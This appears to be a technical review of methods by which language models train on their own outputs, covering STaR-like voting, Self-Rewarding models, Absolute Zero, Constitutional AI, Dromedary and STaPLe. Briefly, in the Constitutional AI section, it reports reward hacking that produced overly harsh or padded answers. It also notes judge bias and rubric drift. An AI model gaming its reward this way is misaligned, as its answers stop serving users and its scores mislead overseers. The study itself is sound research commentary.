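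The method worked on AIME questions even though majority voting produced the correct label for only 37% of them at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "Lucky Hit". Despite the wrong labels, 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of them. When the label was wrong, most of the wrong answers therefore differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

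The 92% figure can mislead, because when the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Suppose two of eight samples share one wrong answer and the other six are wrong in six different ways. The shared answer wins the vote and becomes the label. Six of the eight rewards are then correct, but the update still favours the shared mistake. Most of the useful learning probably comes from questions where the correct answer gets the most votes, and some of it then carries over to the other questions.

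Part of the gain may come from learning to stop and state an answer rather than from better mathematics. MATH-500 problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. Before training, the smaller Qwen model did worse at level 1 (25.9%) than at level 4 (32.5%), so it was probably failing at something other than mathematics. Its level 1 responses averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the level 1 score was 71.2%.

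Work from 2026 mostly tries to make majority-vote labels more trustworthy, although *TTVS* (2026) keeps the voting reward unchanged. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as ones to avoid. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote reduces dozens of solutions to one answer and discards any useful information in the others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable, and notes that other researchers have documented training collapse.

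A stricter threshold should help when errors are scattered, and it might well reject a vote of five out of eight. It can't help when the model makes the same mistake every time, because the agreement is then perfect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses that case by using an outside tool to check the most common answer. This matters because the score no longer comes only from the model.

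### The model's own judgement

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Two good letters of apology will not match word for word, so they must be scored another way. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own responses.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 requests with human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the reasoning and scores in the grading examples itself, and the team kept only the examples where its scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. This is the same filter as in STaR, with human rankings in place of reference answers.

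Each later round then works as follows. The model writes four responses to a new request and grades each of them three times, out of five points. The highest and lowest average scores identify a preferred and a rejected response. Direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs, using the same loss as the reward model for InstructGPT but with r(y) replaced by

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

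where π_ref is the model at the start of the round and β, here 0.1, is a constant. Training thus raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 pairs in one round and 6,942 in the next.

Yuan and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's responses won 9.94% of the comparisons before the self-graded rounds, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. They conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

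The grading instructions may be another reason. They give points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none explicitly for correctness. The long, chatty response to the train question gave the wrong time but could score well on most of these criteria. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges each step of its reasoning instead. Constitutional AI uses written principles to guide a model's judgements of its outputs, and in STaPLe the model writes the principles itself.

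Yuan and colleagues hoped that the model would become a better judge as it became a better writer, and they report that it did. But the self-graded rounds add no new examples of grading, so any improvement in grading is a side effect. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most methods of this type focus on improving the outputs rather than the judge. It also warns that model judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. This is a serious worry when the judge and the writer are the same model. The AlpacaEval results also call for some caution, because the judge there, GPT-4, is itself a model.

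The loop also depended on other models. A separate chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new requests, though Yuan and colleagues showed that the model in training could write them instead. They used Claude 2 to decide which intermediate version to keep.

### Running programs

The methods so far rely on either a person or the model itself to confirm that answers are correct. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided both by having the model invent programming tasks whose answers a computer can work out. The same model acts as the proposer, which writes the tasks, and the solver, which attempts them.

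Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Imagine a program that adds a number of minutes to a clock time. With the input 14:40 and 95, its output is 16:15. Hiding one of the three parts gives three types of task:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The input 15:00 and 75 is also correct, because the checker runs the program and compares outputs.
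- *Induction*: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The checker then tries it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

The proposer receives a few earlier tasks and must write a different one. Python then runs the proposed program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a package banned because it could damage the machine, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the reference answer. The program may well be pointless, but the reference answer is still correct.

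The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s̄, the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r_propose = 0 if s̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − s̄ otherwise.

The proposer's reward discourages tasks that are trivial or impossible. The proposer receives 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, 0.75 if it succeeds in two, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver completes only occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

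People supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and its average across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best other model in their comparison averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had selected. That model started from a different version of Qwen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

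Although the model trained only on programming tasks, it improved more in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, than in coding, where it rose from 56.6 to 61.6. The skill may carry over from coding to mathematics, but some of it may also have been there already. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averages 37.0 in mathematics, only 2.1 points below the coding model after Absolute Zero training. Models trained on selected mathematics problems still did better in that subject, scoring up to 45.8.

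The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion, which is roughly what we would expect from Sutton's argument. But Zhao and colleagues compared each size only with its own starting point, and a test of the Bitter Lesson would also need models of each size trained on human-selected problems. Llama 3.1, from a different model family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from training on selected problems.

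The "Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle is accurate only for the last stage of training. The model had already learned from a large body of human text and code, and people chose the programming language, the three types of task and both rewards.

### Questions from a one-paragraph prompt

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python for checking answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) tries to extend the use of invented tasks to some of these subjects. The method's only input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. A proposer writes a question, and a solver with the same parameters answers it four times.

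The score depends on how hard the answers are to check. In arithmetic and algebra, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, so the solver's reward comes from a majority vote. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. In programming, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction that its program passes. These tests are weaker evidence than the outputs in Absolute Zero, which Python computes. Here the model states the expected output itself, and a mistaken test would penalise a correct program.

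With 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. Chen and colleagues report the best test result from 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the solver only for putting the answer in the required format. This raised accuracy to 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Formatting could therefore account for about a fifth of the gain on multiplication and around 70% of the gain on linear equations. They say their results show genuine gains in reasoning, but the evidence for that is good only on multiplication and much weaker on linear equations.

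Training the proposer mattered less than the method's name suggests. When Chen and colleagues left the proposer untrained, accuracy still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations. The trained proposer did move from simple sums to longer expressions. One of its later questions was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, for which the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the attempts had rounded the same way, the vote would have rewarded the error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that, without outside guidance, the method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

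Chen and colleagues also acknowledge the manual work behind their prompts, writing that "we do not eliminate hand-engineering completely". They had to revise the prompts by hand to keep the questions within suitable limits and the outputs in a usable format. The algebra prompt requires whole-number coefficients, at most two variables and a unique solution, and it has the model write three problems and choose the last, to encourage variety. The programming prompt sets the difficulty, the form of the input and the exact layout of the tests. Chen and colleagues call even this small amount of manual work a bottleneck and a possible source of bias. They also had no safeguard to ensure that the questions were reasonable, safe or relevant.

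### Which human inputs each method removes

People decide what to put in such a prompt, so a method that uses no human-written questions can still depend on human choices about tasks. People also choose the standard for a good answer. Counting votes removes the need for labels, but someone has to decide that agreement counts as success, and that standard suits arithmetic much better than advice.

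All six methods keep the architecture fixed and start from a model trained on human text. Chen and colleagues mention a separate project in which a model generates both the training data and directions for updating its own weights, which begins to automate part of the learning algorithm.

In the table, "kept" means that people still supply the input.

| Method | Architecture and learning algorithm | Training text | Choice of tasks | Labels or preferences | Standard of a good answer | Inspection with the power to stop |
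|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly removed: most of the reasoning, but not the answers | Kept | Kept |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed: a few worked examples remain | Kept | Kept |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed: models write new requests from human examples | Removed after 4,830 starting examples | Kept | Partly removed: Claude 2 picks the version to keep |
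| Absolute Zero | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed: people choose three types of task | Removed: Python supplies the answers | Kept | Kept |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed: people choose the topic and its limits | Removed: votes or model-written tests | Kept | Kept |

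## Principles a model writes for itself

In all six of these methods, people still set the standard for a good answer. For open-ended requests, developers often write that standard down as a list of principles, one of which might be that the assistant should discourage illegal acts. A list used to train or judge a model in this way is called a *constitution*. Researchers wrote the first constitutions, while more recent methods have the model write its own during training.

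### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a harmless assistant at the AI company Anthropic without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. When a request asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The first stage of training corrects such answers:

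1. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for example by pointing out anything harmful, unethical or illegal.
2. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. It now replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy.
3. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting, the team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

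The second stage follows the recipe for InstructGPT, except that a model makes the comparisons about harm. It reads two answers and a principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test somewhat favoured the constitution. The human labels came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers only had to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. In the final test, crowdworkers had to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless answers that dodged the question. Part of the assistant's advantage may therefore come from the changed instructions. Bai and colleagues claim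 that a constitution makes such changes easier, since a developer can edit a sentence instead of collecting human labels again.

Too much training made the assistant overly harsh or led it to pad its answers with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This was reward hacking, so the team rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

Bai and colleagues describe the principles as the only human oversight in the method, though a list of principles is closer to specification than to oversight. People also wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and examples of criticism and revision. The team say they aimed to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", not to remove it. They warn that with less need for human feedback, developers may release models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

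### Dromedary

Constitutional AI needs a model that already follows instructions, and the model it used had learned to do so from human labels. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started instead from a base model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They turned it into an assistant named Dromedary using fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 prompts from which the model generated more requests, 16 principles, and five worked examples.

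To answer an invented request, LLaMA is given all the principles and examples, notes which principles apply, and then writes its answer. One worked example asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The notes cite the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and the answer includes the caveat that the model's knowledge ends in 2021. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on just the requests and answers, without the principles, examples or notes. The finished model can therefore apply the principles without having them in its prompt.

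On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this model picked the better answer 85% of the time, compared with 77% for LLaMA and 87% for ChatGPT. But the answers it wrote were often too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia instead of addressing the question. The team wrote another prompt asking for fuller answers and trained the model on the resulting answers. Its answers improved, but its multiple-choice score fell to 83%.

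Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to anticipate every situation a model will meet, and that competing principles can produce unexpected behaviour. They didn't test what happens when a principle is missing, leaving that to future work, so their results don't show which of the 16 principles mattered.

### How STaPLe finds principles

Both teams found a fault after training and wrote new text by hand to fix it. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, regard this as the main weakness of a fixed constitution, because experts have to foresee every nuance and then amend the rules as new failures appear. Some earlier methods had a stronger model, such as GPT-4, propose the principles. At IBM, the three developed Self-Taught Principle Learning (STaPLe), in which the model being trained proposes the principles itself.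 It is shown a reference answer as a hint, an idea taken from STaR.

Each round has five steps:

1. **First answer.** The model answers a request. If the answer is already close enough to the reference answer, the program moves on to the next request.
2. **Principles.** The model reads the request, its own answer and the reference answer, and names a high-level principle that would bring its answer closer to the reference. It does this 16 times.
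3. **Revision.** For each principle, the model criticises its first answer and rewrites it, this time without seeing the reference answer.
4. **Selection.** The program picks the revision closest to the reference answer. If it is closer than the first answer was, the program stores the request, the first answer, the principle and the revision. Otherwise it discards the request.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on the stored examples. It learns to follow a first answer with a principle and a revision when there is no reference answer to look at.

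The next round repeats this with the updated model and new requests. Yang and colleagues call the principle "derived from the ground truth".

In mathematical terms, the principle is a hidden variable that links the first answer to the reference. Write x for the request, y₁ for the first answer, z for the principle, y₂ for the revision and y* for the reference answer. Training tries to increase the marginal likelihood

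p(y* | x, y₁) = Σ p(y* | x, y₁, z, y₂) · p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ),

where the sum covers every possible principle and revision. The second factor is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, writes this principle and this revision. The first factor is a fixed score for how well the revision matches the reference answer. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts, so Ramji and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between sampling likely values of the hidden variable (steps 1 to 4) and adjusting the parameters to fit them (step 5).

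They make the first factor proportional to a weight

w = f(y₂, y*) − f(y₁, y*) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise,

where f measures similarity. Suppose the first answer has a similarity of 0.30 to the reference, and three revisions have 0.28, 0.41 and 0.36. Their weights are 0, 0.11 and 0.06. If the program sampled revisions in proportion to these weights, it would choose the second about 65% of the time and the third about 35%. The algorithm as published simply keeps the best one, here the revision at 0.41. Fine-tuning then counts all stored examples equally, so a revision that gained 0.01 influences the model as much as one that gained 0.11.

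The model might put the answer into the principle. For the train question, it could propose the principle "State that the train arrives at 16:15", and the revision would match the reference even though the method had not improved. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge this but think that asking for a high-level principle makes it unlikely.

### Similarity as word overlap

Ramji and colleagues use Rouge-L for f. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the shared sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L / (m + n). The program leaves a first answer unchanged if it scores at least 0.4.

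This measure can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. Suppose the reference is the contractor's answer to the train question, "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15", which has 12 words if each time counts as one. The same sentence ending in the wrong time, 16:35, shares 11 of those words and scores 22/24, or 0.92. The answer "16:15" alone is correct but scores 2/13, or 0.15.

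Ramji and colleagues also tried judging similarity with a language model, Phi-4, instead of word overlap. After three rounds, the three models they trained scored 35.6, 40.4 and 39.5 on AlpacaEval with Phi-4 as the judge, and 35.7, 39.4 and 39.8 with word overlap. Using the cruder measure therefore seems to have lowered scores little, if at all, on this benchmark. However, both measures compare answers with the same references, so neither would detect a bad reference.

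### Results by round

The three models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Ramji and colleagues used 50,000 requests in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round. In the first round, the program stored an improved revision for 48% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model.

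They compared STaPLe with the untrained models and with three other methods. One prompts a model to criticise and revise its answer, without training. Another fine-tunes the model on the first 50,000 reference answers. The third is a variant of STaR that trains on the best revisions but leaves out the principles. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

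| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, STaPLe | 26.9 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| Llama, STaR variant | 26.9 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Granite, STaPLe | 30.2 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 38.4 |
| Granite, STaR variant | 30.2 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, STaPLe | 30.4 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, STaR variant | 30.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 37.8 |

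The abstract reports the gain after round three, which is 8 to 10 points. The paper's main table shows gains over the untrained models of 6.5, 8.2 and 9.8 points after round four, but the accompanying text gives 5.3 to 7 points, which matches round one.

In round four, Llama and Granite got worse and Qwen barely improved. In a separate test, a judge model compared each round's answers with those from the round before. The round-four answers won 49.4% of the comparisons for Llama, 47.9% for Granite and 60.8% for Qwen. Ramji and colleagues suggest stopping when this win rate falls below 50%.

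It is unclear how much the repetition itself contributed. Round one produced 61% to 73% of the total gain measured after round three, but also used 71% of the requests. A single round on all 70,000 requests would show whether the later rounds did more than add data.

The principles account for only part of the improvement. After round three, STaPLe scored an average of 9.2 points above the untrained models but only 3.6 above the STaR variant, and its lead over the variant fell to 2.3 after round four. The variant also trains on revisions that the model wrote guided by a principle, so this comparison measures the benefit of having the model state a principle before it revises, rather than the benefit of discovering principles.

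Fine-tuning on the reference answers lowered all three AlpacaEval scores slightly, to 26.4, 30.1 and 30.0. The models therefore probably improved by learning to revise their own answers, not by imitating the references. The references seem to have been useful for identifying the revisions worth learning from.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers in 80 two-turn conversations, the average gain after round three was 0.29 points out of 10. The abstract also reports a gain of 19 to 23 points on IFEval after the same round. IFEval normally checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Here, a judge model decided which of two answers better reflected the principle that the trained model had named, and the gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. This is a weaker achievement than following the user's instructions, because the model chose the principle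 itself.

A revised answer can also follow its principle but get worse in other ways. One published example asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in under 300 words. Llama's first attempt was too long, so the model named the principle "Conciseness and Clarity" and wrote a version within the limit. But the shorter post lists the temple Kinkaku-ji among the sights of Tokyo, while the first attempt had correctly put it in Kyoto.

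### From thousands of principles to a few dozen

STaPLe produces thousands of differently worded principles, too many for people to read, so an optional step before fine-tuning groups them by meaning. A small language model turns each principle into a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm merges neighbouring groups until those that remain are further apart than a chosen threshold. In each group, the program replaces every principle with the medoid, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. The revisions stay the same, even though the model wrote them for the original principles.

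Clustering made little difference to the scores. After round three, the AlpacaEval results were 35.7 for Llama, 39.4 for Granite and 39.8 for Qwen, all within 0.4 points of the results without it. After round four, clustering helped Llama by 1.5 points and changed the other two by less than half a point. Clustering can therefore make a constitution readable without lowering scores much. The results might also mean that the exact principle matters little, and the model benefits mainly from naming some quality to improve before it tries again.

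The published constitutions contain 29 principles for Llama, 35 for Granite and 49 for Qwen. Many are general, such as "Empathy and Compassion" and "Step-by-Step Instructions". Others clearly come from particular requests, such as "Recipe Variety" and a principle about understanding a pet's natural habitat. Granite's most common principles concern conciseness and empathy, which Ramji and colleagues attribute to the summaries and harmlessness dialogues in the training data.

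The constitutions shrank by about half between rounds one and four, which Ramji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were settling on a stable set of principles. But the later rounds also used a fifth as many requests, which would tend to produce fewer groups anyway. They also cite a fall from round to round in the proportion of stored examples with a new principle, which is better evidence.

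At first, the researchers set the clustering threshold by hand, reading the resulting groups and making sure there were at least 30 in each of the first three rounds. They then automated the choice with a search for the threshold that maximises

J = ½ × (average difference between medoids) + ½ × (average similarity of principles to their medoid).

The first term favours a varied constitution, and the second favours groups whose members are similar. On Llama and Granite, automatic thresholds gave almost the same scores as manual ones. After round three, AlpacaEval scores with automatic thresholds were 0.3 points lower for Llama and 0.2 lower for Granite, while MT-Bench scores were slightly higher for both. The program now sets the threshold, but people chose the two terms and weighted them equally.

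### The appeal to the Bitter Lesson

Ramji and colleagues believe their work "keeps with the theme of the Bitter Lesson" when it runs fairly autonomously. They say they aim to limit "human-driven priors or constraints" and cite the clustering and its automation as examples of this.

There is a reasonable case that STaPLe follows Sutton's bitter lesson in how it writes principles. Someone who writes 16 rules for an assistant is building in human knowledge, much as the chess researchers Sutton describes did. STaPLe replaces those rules with a search that generates up to 49 texts per request: the first answer, 16 principles, 16 criticisms and 16 revisions. With more computing power, a developer could search more widely.

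But the search needs reference answers, and these determine what counts as an improvement even when the model writes the principles. They come in equal parts from four existing datasets. HH-RLHF supplies answers that people preferred for being helpful or harmless, and TL;DR supplies people's preferred summaries of Reddit posts. UltraFeedback supplies answers that an AI model rated highly, and HotpotQA supplies stored answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. Ramji and colleagues state that their algorithm still depends on these reference answers, and warn that if someone substituted harmful ones, the model would learn to make its answers worse.

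HH-RLHF comes from the earlier Anthropic project whose harmlessness labels Constitutional AI was designed to do without. By using this dataset, STaPLe brings those labels back, while dropping the human-written principles that Bai and colleagues kept. It may also bring back the labels' faults, including their probable preference for evasive replies.

With more computation, a model can make more attempts at matching each reference answer, but it still needs someone to supply the answers. STaPLe used new ones in each round, 80,000 in total. Reference answers are therefore more like the labelled pictures in Brooks's objection than like convolution, which researchers had to invent only once.

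The experiments also can't show whether the advantage of model-written principles grows with computation, as Sutton's argument implies it should, because all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the number of principles per request is always 16. No comparison uses a human-written constitution either. A direct test would compare model-written principles with Dromedary's 16 principles, or a similar list, using the same models at several sizes.

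### Human review of the principles

Ramji and colleagues appeal to the Bitter Lesson, then immediately recommend that people review the principles in every round to catch harmful or misaligned ones. Outside reviewers would receive several candidate constitutions, choose the best and edit it. If they removed a principle, the developer would delete every training example in that principle's cluster before fine-tuning.

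Such a review would be a human prior, but reading a few dozen short phrases per round takes much less work than labelling thousands of answers. Ramji and colleagues expect it to take far fewer hours than writing a constitution. This is plausible, but they report no trial with reviewers, no measurement of the time needed, and no evidence that reviewers would notice a bad principle.

Reviewers would probably question some of the published principles. One of Llama's principles recommends "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information is unavailable, though the same constitution includes "Transparency and Honesty". A reviewer might accept the first principle if the model labelled its guesses as guesses, but would have to read the training examples to find out whether it did.

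Most of the other principles are so general that hardly anyone would object to them. A reviewer who approved "Conciseness and Clarity" would not have discovered the misplaced temple. Reading the principles would therefore probably catch openly harmful aims, but to check how the model applies acceptable ones, reviewers would also need to read a sample of the revisions, which would take longer.

### Model-written standards in 2026

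Some newer methods also have models write principles using known answers. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), a model sees the correct answer to a problem, compares successful and failed attempts at it, and then adds or edits principles in the system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each task. In *MAC* (2026), Thareja, Gupta and colleagues use several model agents to propose, edit and reject rules based on labelled examples. They report results comparable to fine-tuning, without changing the model's parameters.

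Other work examines whether a constitution extracted from human preferences represents the people who expressed them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* searches for principles that let a model reconstruct people's choices between answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) applies this earlier method to one set of preferences, using two language models. The two resulting constitutions predicted the choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but one emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while the other emphasised practical advice and avoiding repetition. A constitution can therefore fit people's choices without describing the reasons for them. The same caution seems to apply to STaPLe, where three models produced three different constitutions from the same requests.

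*Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to address this by using the reasons and values that people state, as well as their choices. Survey respondents strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whatever constitution it receives, including unfamiliar ones. The training needs no human annotation but draws on a large pool of principles that came from people.

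Other methods grade answers with rubrics (lists of criteria) that change as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) explains that a fixed rubric may be too strict early in training, when every answer gets a low score and the model has little to learn from. It trains a rubric generator against the model so that the criteria become more demanding as the answers improve, and claims that this works without external supervision. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has a model propose and update the criteria for its own reasoning, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) adjusts when to train the model and when to train the rubric generator.

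These methods go further than STaPLe because the criteria can change without a reference answer to constrain them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that training the model and its criteria together risks feedback loops, gradual drift in the criteria and dependence on the evaluator. If a rubric drifted towards qualities the model already produces easily, the scores could keep rising while the answers became less useful to people.

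## What a model can and cannot teach itself

When a model supplies both the answers and the criteria for judging them, nothing enters the training from outside. This invites a simple objection: a model's outputs can't contain information about the world that the model doesn't already have, so it should learn nothing from them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect the objection to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let W be the facts about the world, θ a model, and θ′ a model that learns only from θ's outputs. Then

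I(W; θ′) ≤ I(W; θ),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that never learned when a particular bridge opened can't find out by questioning itself.

The usual reply is that a model may lack computation rather than information. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games to find good moves. Similarly, a language model may have the information it needs to answer a question but rarely answer correctly. Huang, Block and colleagues call this "hidden knowledge" and treat self-improvement as a way to make it easier to reach.

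The inequality also applies only to a closed loop. STaR's reference answers come from people, so they can bring in new facts. Python supplies the answers in Absolute Zero and is a borderline case, because a program's output follows from the program. It mostly contributes reliable computation that the model would otherwise do itself, with mistakes.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues use the word *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain of. They write r_self(y | x) for the model's own score of a response y to a question x. A perfectly sharpened model always gives the response with the highest score:

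ŷ(x) = arg max over y of r_self(y | x).

The simplest such score is the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole response. This is easy to calculate for any one response by adding the log probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable response is much harder because there are so many to compare. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

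Suppose a model begins its answer to the train question with "The" 60% of the time and with "95" the other 40%. After "The", it has many possible wordings, each with a probability of at most 20%. After "95", it writes the same correct solution 90% of the time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it begins with "The" and produces a response with an overall probability of at most 12%. It misses the correct solution, which has a probability of 36%.

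Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether more probable responses are also better, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and college science. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. The chosen response was more accurate than a single random response for every model on every set. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one set, but accuracy fell in some cases. This happened either because the model was too weak for its certainty to be a useful sign of correctness, or because the most probable response was short and skipped the reasoning.

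They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics and by 12% on logic, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the team chose model and task combinations that already looked promising and reported the best version from each training run.

In their theory, sharpening is also limited by the probability the model already gives the best response. If that probability is q, the model needs about 1/q samples to find the response once, so finding a one-in-a-million response is impractical. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in general, methods which only draw and score samples can't avoid this requirement. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid it, but their proof of this assumes additional structure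 in the model.

### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening works only if a model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this directly. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's responses by the true standard, and let f* be the same model after it has filtered or reweighted its responses using its own judgement. The *generation-verification gap* is

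gap(f) = J(f*) − J(f).

The model that answered the train question eight times was right twice, an accuracy of 25%. If it reviews its answers and accepts both correct ones and two wrong ones, the accepted answers are 50% accurate and the gap is 25 points. If it accepts answers at random, the expected gap is zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement, in this case 25/75, or a third.

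The gap measures self-improvement better than a before-and-after test score does. In one experiment, two models improved more after a round of training than their gap could explain. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning the required answer format.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 responses to each question. The smallest models had no positive gap in mathematics under nearly any method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, when the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew with pretraining computation. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation. This is encouraging for anyone who applies the Bitter Lesson to self-improvement, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

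Two kinds of task produced little or no gap:

- **Trivia.** On 3,610 factual questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly, but their gaps were all below one point. Someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened can't easily recognise the right year either.
- **Sudoku.** Checking a finished puzzle is much easier than solving it, so Song and colleagues expected a gap. On 4-by-4 puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and had no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and filtering raised this to 26%. Smaller models have probably seen a lot of mathematics marking in their training text but very little Sudoku marking.

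The Sudoku result shows that a model may be unable to check answers that are easy to check in principle.

Song and colleagues also repeated the loop on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the models were more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

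### The arithmetic of voting

A majority vote is another way for a model to judge its own answers. Take a yes-or-no question that each sample answers correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among three samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

V(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, V(p) is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, V(p) is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. The change, V(p) − p, equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so voting helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below.

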